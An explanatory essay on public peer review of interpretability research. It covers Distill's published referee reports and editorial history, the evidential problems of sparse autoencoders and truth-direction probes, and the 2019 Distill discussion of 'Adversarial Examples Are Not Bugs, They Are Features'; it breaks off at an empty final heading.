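# Open Reviewer Reports and Public Commentary on Interpretability Papers

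## What interpretability papers claim and how they are reviewed in public

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Engineers design the training process, but nobody writes the rules the network follows. Training produces those rules in the form of millions or billions of numerical weights. When the trained network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers search the activations and weights for parts they can describe in human terms.

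In much interpretability work, researchers look for phenomena and form concepts before they have a settled hypothesis or test. Such exploratory work fits poorly with peer review, in which other experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some of the field has nonetheless reviewed its papers in public. The online journal Distill published its referees' reports, the AI company Anthropic has published outsiders' comments alongside its own papers, and several large machine-learning conferences use OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews of many submissions.

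Does public review improve exploratory work, or mainly add deference and noise? Deference means judging a paper by the standing of its authors or earlier commenters rather than by the evidence. Noise is variation in scores or comments that is unrelated to the paper's quality. Confidential review has both problems too, so it is a fairer comparison for public review than an ideal referee would be.

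### What a paper offers

An interpretability paper typically offers a feature, a mechanism or a new instrument.

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents internally. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with authors from several leading laboratories, that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. Researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of the network's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, the state at each word and layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed way of weighting those numbers, and the weighted sum gives the strength of the feature.

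A mechanism is an account of how parts of the network together produce a behaviour. The usual evidence is an intervention. For example, researchers run the model on "the capital of France is", replace one activation with the corresponding one from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that part of the network matters for that answer. Researchers call a set of such parts a circuit.

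The best-known recent tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features. Its encoder turns the activations x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction d for each entry and rebuilds x as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ and so on. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each input from only a few directions. A person or another language model then names each entry based on the text on which it is active.

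Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. These descriptions are guesses, but Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly presented them as conclusions before validating them. A good description should predict activations on new inputs or an odd failure, or let someone rebuild the part by hand.

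### Why exploratory claims are hard to referee

A referee usually cannot check whether a method has found a model's real features, because nobody knows which features a large model contains. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial activations from 3,200 known features and training four current designs of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered a decent result, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. On a real language model, autoencoders with key parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do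 Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that autoencoders often score about as well on a language model with random weights as on a trained one. Referees normally accepted such scores as proof of real features, but these results show that the scores are weak evidence.

Interpretability researchers also have no agreed benchmark. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) notes that researchers compare sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity but circuit-finding methods by faithfulness or the amount of computation they need, so improvements reported in different papers are often hard to compare. It leaves open whether explanations of mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

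*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a flip rate of 0.73 for findings about circuits when the analyst makes different but defensible choices. Fixing the metric, the most influential single choice, removes only 0.14 of that. The wording of claims also leaves room for interpretation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot study with language models among the annotators, and Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. A referee still has to decide what "encodes" means in a given paper before deciding whether the claim is true.

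*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 note by Olah and Jermyn, argues that demanding more numbers can make things worse, since careful measurement of a metric that nobody has tied to the property of interest only looks rigorous. In an example from their own group, summary statistics made a new training method look promising until someone inspected the features. Olah and Jermyn put more trust in what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too intricate to come from noise or from the measuring device, as with the first drawings of cells under a microscope. They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself this way. This is uncomfortable for referees, because the evidence now includes the authors' judgment of what they saw, and the authors have usually spent far longer looking than the referees have.

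Passing peer review does little to settle whether a paper's claims are correct. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a type of algebra. It took a third paper to show that each account was partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare.

### A direction for truth, and what a referee could check

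In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They recorded the activations at the end of each statement and averaged them separately for true and false statements. The difference between the averages, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a candidate "truth direction", and a simple classifier, or probe, classifies a statement as true if its activations lie far enough along θ. They claimed that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements linearly.

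A referee could ask:

- Does the direction carry over to other subjects? Marks and Tegmark tested this themselves. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy.
- Could the wording alone give the answer away? *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supplied this check three years later. On negated statements about Spanish words, a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.50, which is chance, where the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99.
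- Is it truth, or something that travels with truth? True sentences are often also likely sentences. Marks and Tegmark therefore built a control direction from text with likely and unlikely endings, and it classified truth poorly. But pushing activations along it changed the model's answers surprisingly well, and they could not say why. They also grant that their data cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".
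- Does the network use the direction? They added θ to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved, with 0 for no effect and 1 for full conversion to "true". The best direction in the middle-sized model scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they pushed true statements towards "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 16 models, ranks the mean-difference probe weakest on causal effect, so this result depends a good deal on the set-up.
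- Does it hold at other layers and on harder statements? Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes from early layers of Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perfect on plain statements about cities and almost exactly backwards on negated ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. Probes trained on simple facts still failed on statements that required counting through a list of five cities.
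- Would the same procedure find something in a network that has learned nothing? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that got "significant" responses from a dead fish. It shows a probe picking up the sentiment of film reviews, at better than trivial accuracy, from a language model with random weights.
- Do the words fit the experiment? By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, a working probe shows that truth is decodable from the activations, and a working push shows that changing them changes the answers. Neither shows that this is the one place where the model keeps track of truth.

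None of these checks requires knowing the right answer in advance. Other researchers later ran some of them, with mixed results. The wording check strengthened the claim, while the work on layers and counting narrowed it from truth in general to something closer to the recall of simple facts. A good reviewer could have asked for both in 2023. Lan and colleagues, who tabulate checks of this kind, warn against turning them into a pass mark, since a study can satisfy a checklist and seem more rigorous than it is.

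### The forms of public review

Who can ask such questions, and when, depends on the form of review. The baseline is confidential review, in which an editor sends the manuscript to experts without telling the authors who they are, and the publisher keeps the reports private. *Peer Review and Its Discontents*, a history and critique of the practice, points out that this secrecy has made peer review hard to study. The table compares confidential review with the public forms, though practice varies within each row.

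| Form | Who chooses the reviewers | Named? | When they write | Can the authors reply? | Can the paper still change? | Are rejected papers visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential review | Editor | Usually not | Before publication | Yes, in private | Yes | No |
| Distill's published reports | Editor | If the reviewer wishes | Before publication; readers can add issues later | Yes | Yes | Only if the authors share the reviews |
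| Discussion article | Editor | Yes | After publication | Yes, in print beside the comments | Rarely | No |
| Comments appended to a laboratory's paper | The authors or their laboratory | Usually | Around or after release | Yes, on a page they control | Yes | No rejection stage |
| Invited commentary | The authors, their laboratory or an editor | Yes | Often from a draft | Yes | If the commentators see a draft | No rejection stage |
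| OpenReview thread | Conference or journal organisers | Usually not | Before the decision | Yes, in a rebuttal | Yes, within the venue's rules | At some venues |
| Uninvited critique | Critics choose themselves | Often, or under a pseudonym | After release | Yes, if they care to | Only if the authors revise it | No rejection stage |

The column on who chooses the reviewers probably matters most. At Distill, an editor chose them, and the rules required a substitute when the editor had a conflict of interest. For appended comments and most laboratory commentaries, the people under review choose their own reviewers. The field has moved somewhat toward this arrangement. Distill is on indefinite hiatus, and Anthropic's interpretability team cites this as its reason for publishing on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

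The last column shows a limit on what readers can learn from the records. If only accepted papers have public records, readers can see how review affected those papers but not which papers it kept out, rightly or wrongly.

### The argument over openness, and three tests

The case for open review is strongest for exploratory work. When a claim rests on interpretation, readers need to know a competent sceptic's doubts, but confidential review discards them once the editor has decided. With a published report, other researchers can see which step looked weak and check the referee's judgment. According to Lan and colleagues, much of the useful criticism of interpretability papers is now in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers cannot find it and it can disappear.

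However, public review does not supply the ground truth that interpretability lacks, and it gives people new reasons to be polite. A junior researcher who signs a harsh report on a senior one takes a career risk. With no test to settle a dispute, readers rely on reputation, and can mistake a friendly comment from a famous scientist for confirmation. Reviewers are already unreliable in private. *Peer Review and Its Discontents* cites a study of clinical neuroscience in which referees agreed little more often than chance, and one in orthopaedics in which referees who could see the authors' names favoured famous ones. Commentators on a laboratory's paper always know whose it is, and if their judgements are no better than those referees', publishing them only spreads the errors to more readers.

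Argument alone will not decide between these positions, since both describe things that plausibly happen. Three tests can be put to the records:

1. Did the review change a claim or an analysis? A new experiment or a withdrawn conclusion counts for much more than a softened adjective. Confidential review changes papers too, out of sight, so a change made after a public report does not by itself show that publicity did any good.
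2. Did it raise an error that someone later confirmed? This guards against giving credit for objections that merely sound clever. It needs a later replication, correction or admission, and many criticisms never get one. Those count neither for the reviewer nor against.
3. Did the judgement depend on evidence, or on reputation and chance? A single report rarely reveals this, because a deferential review can cite plenty of evidence. The better way to find out is by experiment: give the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers, or show some reviewers the authors' names and hide them from others.

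## Distill's published reviewer reports, 2017–2021

Distill was a web-only machine-learning journal. Volunteers formally launched it in 2017 and stopped taking submissions in July 2021. It specialised in explanation, often through interactive diagrams, and published several influential early articles on what happens inside image-recognition networks. Its published reviewer reports are close to ordinary peer review without the secrecy, since an editor still chose the referees and made the decision.

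### From repository to published article

The process ran on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A GitHub project, or repository, keeps every earlier version of its files. It also has a list of "issues", numbered discussion threads that programmers mostly use for bug reports. Distill used these threads for peer review. According to Distill's guide for authors, the steps were:

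1. The authors put a complete draft in a repository, which they could keep private. They gave Distill's reviewing account access to it and emailed the editors.
2. An editor decided whether the draft suited the journal, which took about one to four weeks.
3. The editor recruited outside referees for the perspectives the article needed, and their reports went into the repository as issues. This took about one to three months, depending heavily on how quickly the authors responded.
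4. If the editor accepted the article, Distill made the repository public, reviews included, and moved it to the journal's own account.
5. Readers could then open issues of their own, under the eye of moderators. If the authors did not deal with a significant one, Distill could display it in the margin of the article.

In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020), a Distill author advised others to expect drafting and review to each take about twice as long as for a conference paper.

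The margin rule was the boldest part of the design. A critic of an ordinary journal article has to persuade an editor to print a letter, and later readers of the article may never see it. Distill could put the objection next to the claim. But it said only that it might do so, and the rule was useful only if readers raised serious objections.

Readers who commented on Distill articles mostly proofread them. Distill (2018) reported in an August update that readers had sent in typo corrections and more thorough edits, and had started some discussions with an author. The comments on Distill's 2021 article on multimodal neurons were similar. Ecosyste.ms' *distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests* indexes the threads and proposed edits for that article. The first five entries are three reviews, the authors' response and the editorial decision, all posted from the journal's reviewing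 account, which lets referees publish unsigned reports. Of the next ten entries, six are corrections to typos, spelling or wording, and another is a complaint that the text and image of one figure do not match. Nine of the ten were still open more than three years later.

This is one article, and the journal went on hiatus a few months after publishing it, so a tidy list is unlikely. Still, the pattern makes sense, because checking an experiment can take weeks, while correcting a typo takes a minute. Distill tried to reduce the time needed for checking by linking diagrams to notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code behind a figure. By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles with such links. Opening a notebook is much less than replicating a result, but few journals offered readers notebooks at all.

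### What the referees scored

Distill's referees worked from a worksheet, which authors could also use on their own drafts. Version 0.3 has eleven items scored from 1 to 5 and some open questions.

| Part | Scored from 1 to 5 | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | How significant are the contributions, given the article's length? | What type of contribution is it? |
| Outstanding communication | Is the article well organised and focused? Is it well written, without needless jargon? How good is the style of the diagrams and interfaces? How much do the diagrams, interfaces or new ways of thinking add? How readable is it, given the difficulty of the topic? | Comments |
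| Scientific correctness and integrity | Are the claims well supported, and the experiments well designed and fairly interpreted? Does the article critically evaluate its limitations? How easy would it be to replicate or falsify the results? Does it cite relevant work? Overall, does it show strong intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene? | Comments |

Distill's reviewer worksheet has five scores for communication and five for science. It has no formula for combining them and no line for recommending acceptance or rejection, so the editor had to weigh them. The even split matters when judging whether review improved the research, because a referee could conscientiously fill in the communication half without addressing any scientific claim. The resulting report might lead to a much better article with the same conclusions.

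In interpretability, a paper's presentation can be hard to separate from its evidence, because a picture is often the evidence. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 Distill article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, is about generating images that show what a part of a network responds to. The most photorealistic images come from adding a second model that has learned what real pictures look like, but it may then be unclear which details come from that model and which from the network under study. A referee who asked for clearer pictures would seem to be giving design advice, but could be pushing the authors towards a less trustworthy method.

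The worksheet's most useful rule for exploratory work lets authors include thoughtful conjecture if they clearly present it as conjecture. A referee can tell whether a reader would mistake a guess about a network for a finding, even though the referee usually cannot tell whether the guess is right. Distill's guide also required the high-level description of a piece of work to match its results. Together, these rules address the habit of presenting guesses as conclusions, which Sharkey and colleagues later criticised.

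Labelling a guess does not test it, though, and people who cite an article can easily drop the label. The worksheet's item on replication and falsification partly makes up for this, since an unfalsifiable conjecture should score badly there. The worksheet does not require particular controls, such as running the same method on a network with random weights, so referees requested them only if they thought of them.

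### Three articles and nine referees

*Feature Visualization* was the first of three linked articles about the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Its method adjusts an image step by step so that a chosen part of the network responds more strongly. On its own, this produces noise, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted, rotated and rescaled the image between steps and adjusted it in a different mathematical form. They thought the results looked much better but acknowledged that a fair comparison was hard. They also could not tell whether the new form only sped up the search or changed its result.

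In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined such images with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues took one activation from each of a million images and arranged the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell and drew a picture of each average.

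Olah was a Distill editor as well as an author of all three articles, so each time somebody else had to handle the review.

| Article | Who handled the review | Referees |
|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Ian Goodfellow | Three anonymous |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Justin Gilmer | Qiqi Yan, Guillaume Alain and one anonymous |
| *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* | Phillip Isola | David Bau and two anonymous |

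Three of the nine referees signed their reports. The other six stayed anonymous even though their reports would be public, which may suggest that signing carries a risk, though anonymity is also the custom. The referees probably knew whose work they were judging, because a GitHub repository normally shows whose account it belongs to, so they could have deferred to an editor of the journal.

The acting editors did, however, find reviewers who knew enough to object. Yan had co-written the paper on one of the attribution methods that the 2018 article cites. Bau was the first author of a paper on a different technique for identifying what individual units detect. The field was also small enough that Gilmer had co-written two of the papers cited in the article whose review he handled.

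Such referees had plenty to question in the 2018 article. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues devoted a section to how far readers should trust its displays. They reported that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars, a problem that researchers later tried to solve with sparse autoencoders. They also acknowledged evidence that many attribution methods are unreliable. When inputs interact, the credit each one receives can depend on the path the calculation takes from a baseline to the actual input. They argued that this is no problem between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear, and a referee can check that argument on paper. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution between high-level features is more consistent, and gave no figures. By the worksheet's standards, the section describes the limitations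 well but supports its claims unevenly.

The 2019 article has a stronger test. Its map suggested that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 images. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with random noise to check whether it worked merely by covering part of the picture.

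The map had yielded a prediction that could have failed, which is more valuable than attractive pictures. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested the patches on only one model and picked some of their examples for brevity, and that the map could change a good deal with the settings of the layout method.

The acknowledgments do not make clear how much of this was due to the referees. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues thank them for significantly improving the paper but do not identify any claim that changed, and they credit the numerical analysis of the patches to Schubert, a co-author. In the 2018 article, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues credit detailed feedback from eight colleagues with greatly strengthening the article and thank the three official referees for taking the time to review it. *Feature Visualization* gives special thanks to Goodfellow, without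 whom, its authors write, they could not have published at all.

Acknowledgements tend to be polite, so this is thin evidence. It shows that people outside the author teams reviewed the articles and that one team found this valuable. It doesn't meet the first of the three tests, which requires a changed claim or analysis. Readers can run that test properly on Distill articles because a repository holds the successive drafts alongside the reports. They can compare an objection with the draft that prompted it and with the next version. A change that follows a report may still have another cause, since colleagues and editors were also giving advice.

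### The missing rejections

When Distill did not publish a submission, its authors decided whether anyone else would see the reviews. Distill warned that its standards meant rejecting many articles, including good ones that could be published elsewhere, so many reviews are probably missing from the public record. Editors also screened out some submissions before review, so no reports were written for them.

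The published reports make the referees look kinder than they were, because most of the reports that led to rejection are missing. This gap also hides the mistakes that matter most for exploratory work. If a referee rejected an article because it had no quantitative test, and another group confirmed the finding two years later, the report would be excellent evidence that peer review is too conservative for this kind of research, but it would remain in a private repository. A report that stopped an appealing but false claim would also stay private, and the referee would get no credit.

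Letting authors choose does not solve this, because an author has an obvious reason to publish a rejection that looks unfair and withhold one that was right. The rule was still considerate, because a rejected author could try another journal without a public record of failure, and compulsory publication might have discouraged submissions.

### What the editors reported

Distill's editors twice published frank accounts of how the journal was going. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers. The editors had realised early on that most researchers lacked the design skills needed for Distill articles, so they coached authors, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. If all 12 papers had needed that much, the editors, who were volunteers with research jobs, would have spent 240 to 960 hours on coaching.

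Mentoring authors also made it harder for editors to judge their work. The same editor might spend weeks improving an article and then have to decide whether to reject it, a double role that Distill called paralysing. As a result, some authors got slow, indecisive reviews. The editors ended the mentoring policy and set up a procedure for finding acting editors. Until then, when an editor had a conflict of interest, which turned out to be often, they had gone through the journal's steering committee, particularly Goodfellow. They expected such conflicts to become less of a problem as the team grew.

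In the 2018 update, the editors also worried that their standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were mature, and that this might be bad for the field. They considered ways to support early-stage work but changed no policy on it at the time.

The main problems remained three years later. When Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which became indefinite, the editors described burnout among several volunteers. They had spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, and although they had cut back, every article still needed significant work. Their advice often came too late, because the foundations of the article were already set. Some authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for their work but would have made the editor's decision even less independent.

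Conflicts of interest also persisted, because few people wanted to write this kind of article and many of those who did were Distill's editors or became editors later. Satyanarayan, for instance, co-wrote the 2018 article on building blocks and joined the editorial team the same year. Critics thought Distill served to promote its editors, even when an independent editor made the decisions. The editors disagreed, but the criticism led them to withhold several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

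The editors had also lost faith in the reason for making Distill a journal, which was to win academic credit for work in unusual formats. They now believed that open-minded institutions would take good work seriously wherever it appeared and that conservative ones would not be persuaded. They thought the real obstacles to such articles were the effort and the rare mix of skills they required.

### Which problems came from openness

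These problems came mostly from Distill's design standards and from its attempt to both coach authors and judge their work. Very few came from publishing the reviews. With confidential reports, the coaching would have taken just as many hours, the editors would still have had to judge authors they had helped, and institutions would have been no quicker to recognise an interactive diagram.

Conflicts of interest arose because the field was small, and openness probably helped with them. At a confidential journal, readers would have had to trust that someone independent had handled an editor's article. Distill's readers could see that Gilmer or Isola had handled it and decide whether that was independent enough. Openness gave critics more material, which must have been unpleasant for the editors, but it didn't create the conflicts.

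The cause of the delay in sharing early results is less clear. The editors blamed their own expectations of polish, which seems right but incomplete. A permanent public list of objections also gives authors, especially junior ones, a reason to hold back half-formed ideas. The editors' two accounts don't show how much this mattered, or whether people refused to review or softened their reports because the text would be public. Editors are less likely to know what a referee chose to leave out than what caused their own exhaustion.

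The editors' case for self-publication also seems weaker for Distill's own articles than for most papers. They argued that authors who publish their own work can move fast, choose any format and ignore the scope of existing journals. They doubted that journal review is good at catching errors, and thought it made little sense for most papers because the few people who read them are the same researchers who would have to referee them. That may be true of most papers, but Distill had over a million readers by August 2018. Most of those readers could not have refereed an interpretability article, so they were the ones who stood to gain from an expert's published doubts.

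The editors also praised informal review, in which authors ask colleagues for comments before publishing. They found it faster, smoother and more constructive, partly because the reviewers are helping someone they know and do not have to decide whether to accept the paper. The acknowledgments in the 2018 article fit that description. Informal review can improve a draft, but it is a poor way to find out whether the draft is wrong. Distill's own conflict rules required an acting editor at arm's length from the authors for this reason. Self-publication avoids the appearance of corruption by no longer claiming independence, which leaves readers who want an independent opinion worse off. The editors recommended publishing joint work on one-off websites that belong to no institution, so that it stays on neutral ground. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which took over some of Distill's formats,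 is a laboratory's own site.

Distill's editors still wanted some organised review, but thought it would catch more errors if it concentrated on important or controversial papers. They based this on Distill's experience with discussion articles, including one on a much-debated paper about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The editors reported that reviewers had been willing to put orders of magnitude more energy into a review when they felt that the paper mattered to the community and that others would count the review as a scientific contribution.

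## The 2019 discussion article on adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are images with changes too slight for a person to see that can still fool an image classifier. In the much-debated paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the classifier is responding to real patterns in the images. These patterns help to predict the right answer, but people cannot see them and an attacker can easily reverse them. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as a bug and blamed limited training data or the odd geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

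Interpretability methods such as feature visualisation add constraints so that people can understand the pictures they produce. If a network relies on patterns people cannot see, those constraints hide part of what it uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that no explanation of such a network could be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. This is broader than the usual sense in interpretability, because no network has to compute f. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguished:

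- Useful features, which agree with the label on average: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- Robust features, which stay useful even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every input: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- Useful but non-robust features, which pass the first condition and fail the second.

A tiny change to the pixels cannot remove a dog's ears, so a detector for ears is probably robust. A faint texture spread over the whole image might predict "dog" just as well, but an attacker could reverse it with an equally tiny change. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network will probably learn to use both features.

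In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to resist attacks and then rebuilt every training image from the features that network used. To do this, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the robust network's final activations matched those for the original. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt images classified 85% of normal test images correctly, and 48% under a mild attack. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 95% and 4%. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the images instead, a network trained on the results had less than 1% accuracy under attack.

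Ilyas, posting on Reddit as andrew_ilyas, told a reader that this kind of result shows what a classifier does when only robust features are available. It doesn't show what happens when robust and non-robust features are both available, which the second experiment addresses.

### Two datasets with wrong labels

The second experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the deterministic version, the target is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
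3. Change the image slightly, in 100 small steps, until the classifier reports the target. This is the standard attack, projected gradient descent.
4. Label the changed image with the target. To a person it looks like a cat that somebody has mislabelled.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on untouched photographs with correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes. The new networks were surprisingly accurate.

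| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The deterministic result is lower but more striking, because everything a person can see in those images points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned "things that look like cats are deer" would fit the training data and then get every new cat wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the invisible changes.

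The same idea could explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from the deterministic dataset were easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

### Six comments in three months

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments from six researchers, with a reply to each. Distill published it on 6 August 2019, after Ilyas and colleagues released the original paper on 6 May. Everyone who took part is listed as an author, so a comment counted as a publication that others could cite. Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on a personal blog, had suggested the format.

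Some commenters were already working on the results when Distill found them, and Distill approached others for their expertise in the subject. Chris Olah edited the discussion, although the paper had named his work on feature visualisation among the methods that hide predictive features. The commenters could test the paper's claims directly because Ilyas and colleagues had released their code, models and datasets.

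The editors' later view of how hard reviewers are willing to work is based largely on this discussion. They reported that some commenters spent weeks on replications and new experiments, and that some changed their minds along the way, occasionally more than once. The editors were assessing their own experiment, but five of the six comments contain new experiments or calculations, which supports their account.

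Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, and each rebuilt the experiment on wrong labels. Goh reproduced both versions. Nakkiran reproduced the deterministic one with two kinds of attack, and also found that a network trained on the released robust images seemed fairly robust. Nobody reported a failed replication. This is good evidence that the effect is real, although the two were not working in isolation, since both had OpenAI affiliations and each thanked the other for technical discussions. The replications left open what the effect meant.

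### How a robust feature leaks into random labels

In the random dataset, an image of a cat is as likely to be labeled "dog" as any other class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore wrote that robust features in this dataset are uncorrelated with the labels and useless for classification. Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the attack itself could reintroduce a small correlation between robust features and labels.

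The authors illustrated the problem in their reply with a single feature f that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the attack can move f by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because such a small change can't make +1 negative. They then considered assigning the labels at random and pushing each image towards its label.

| Image | Assigned label | f before the attack | f after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
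| Cat | Cat | +1 | +1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | +1 | +0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −1 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1 | −1.1 |

Before the attack, f averages zero under both labels. Afterwards, it averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network could learn from this small difference that a higher f means "cat". On new photographs, f is +1 or −1, so the network would classify them correctly using an entirely visible feature.

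Deterministic targets prevent this. Every cat is labeled "dog" and has f = +0.9, and every dog is labeled "cat" and has f = −0.9. The feature is now strongly associated with the wrong label, and the attack is too weak to reverse that.

Goh measured the leak on CIFAR-10 with ten robust features, each a weighted sum of pixels. A simple classifier trained on the random dataset with only these features got 23.5% of normal test images right. When trained on the deterministic dataset, it got 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh called the first figure a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more. He thought the second made it plausible that non-robust features accounted for most of the deterministic result.

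Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that total seems to come from the wrong column. The result on Restricted ImageNet is 88%, and the result on CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. If 63.3% is the right total, the leak could account for more than a third of the accuracy, not about a quarter. The reply to Goh does not mention the discrepancy, and the published comment still gives 88%, so several expert readers apparently missed it.

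The authors accepted Goh's point and said that the risk of leakage was one of their main reasons for building the deterministic dataset. They had not mentioned this in their original description of the two datasets. The public exchange therefore revealed and quantified a weakness that the authors already knew about.

### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no others. The standard attack changes an image in whatever direction makes the target network misclassify it. Nakkiran added the condition that ten other networks trained for the same task should still classify the image correctly. This steers the attack away from patterns that all the networks share and towards quirks of the target.

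Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic experiment with both kinds of example, first limiting the total change to an image and then the change to each pixel. The last two columns show how a new network, trained on the resulting images, classified normal test photographs. It could give the correct class or the next class on the list. The next class is the answer it would give if it had learned from the visible content of its training images.

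| Attack | Limit on | Fools a fresh network | Correct class | Next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Total change | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Total change | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard | Each pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | Each pixel | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on Nakkiran's examples, the new network learned the wrong labels it was given and almost nothing about the correct classes. Adversarial examples of this kind are bugs in the sense of the paper's title, and Nakkiran concluded that whether one finds features or bugs depends on how one looks for them.

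A second demonstration used images that were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A simple rule separates these classes perfectly and withstands very large changes to the pixels. A network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed almost every prediction. The images contained no hidden pattern to exploit, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

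In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the authors replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They had argued that adversarial examples will persist after researchers fix the bugs, because some of them come from useful features. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supports their account, which predicts that a new network will learn nothing from examples that do not transfer between networks. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of network designs, it fit the existing trend.

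This is a good reply, but it doesn't address a conflicting result in the table. It cites the original paper's finding that networks trained on the deterministic dataset follow the invisible patterns more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's replication agrees when the attack limits the total change to an image. When the attack instead limits the change to each pixel, the network followed the visible content more often (40.4% versus 23.7%). The preference for non-robust features may therefore depend on the attack.

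### Learning from a model's mistakes

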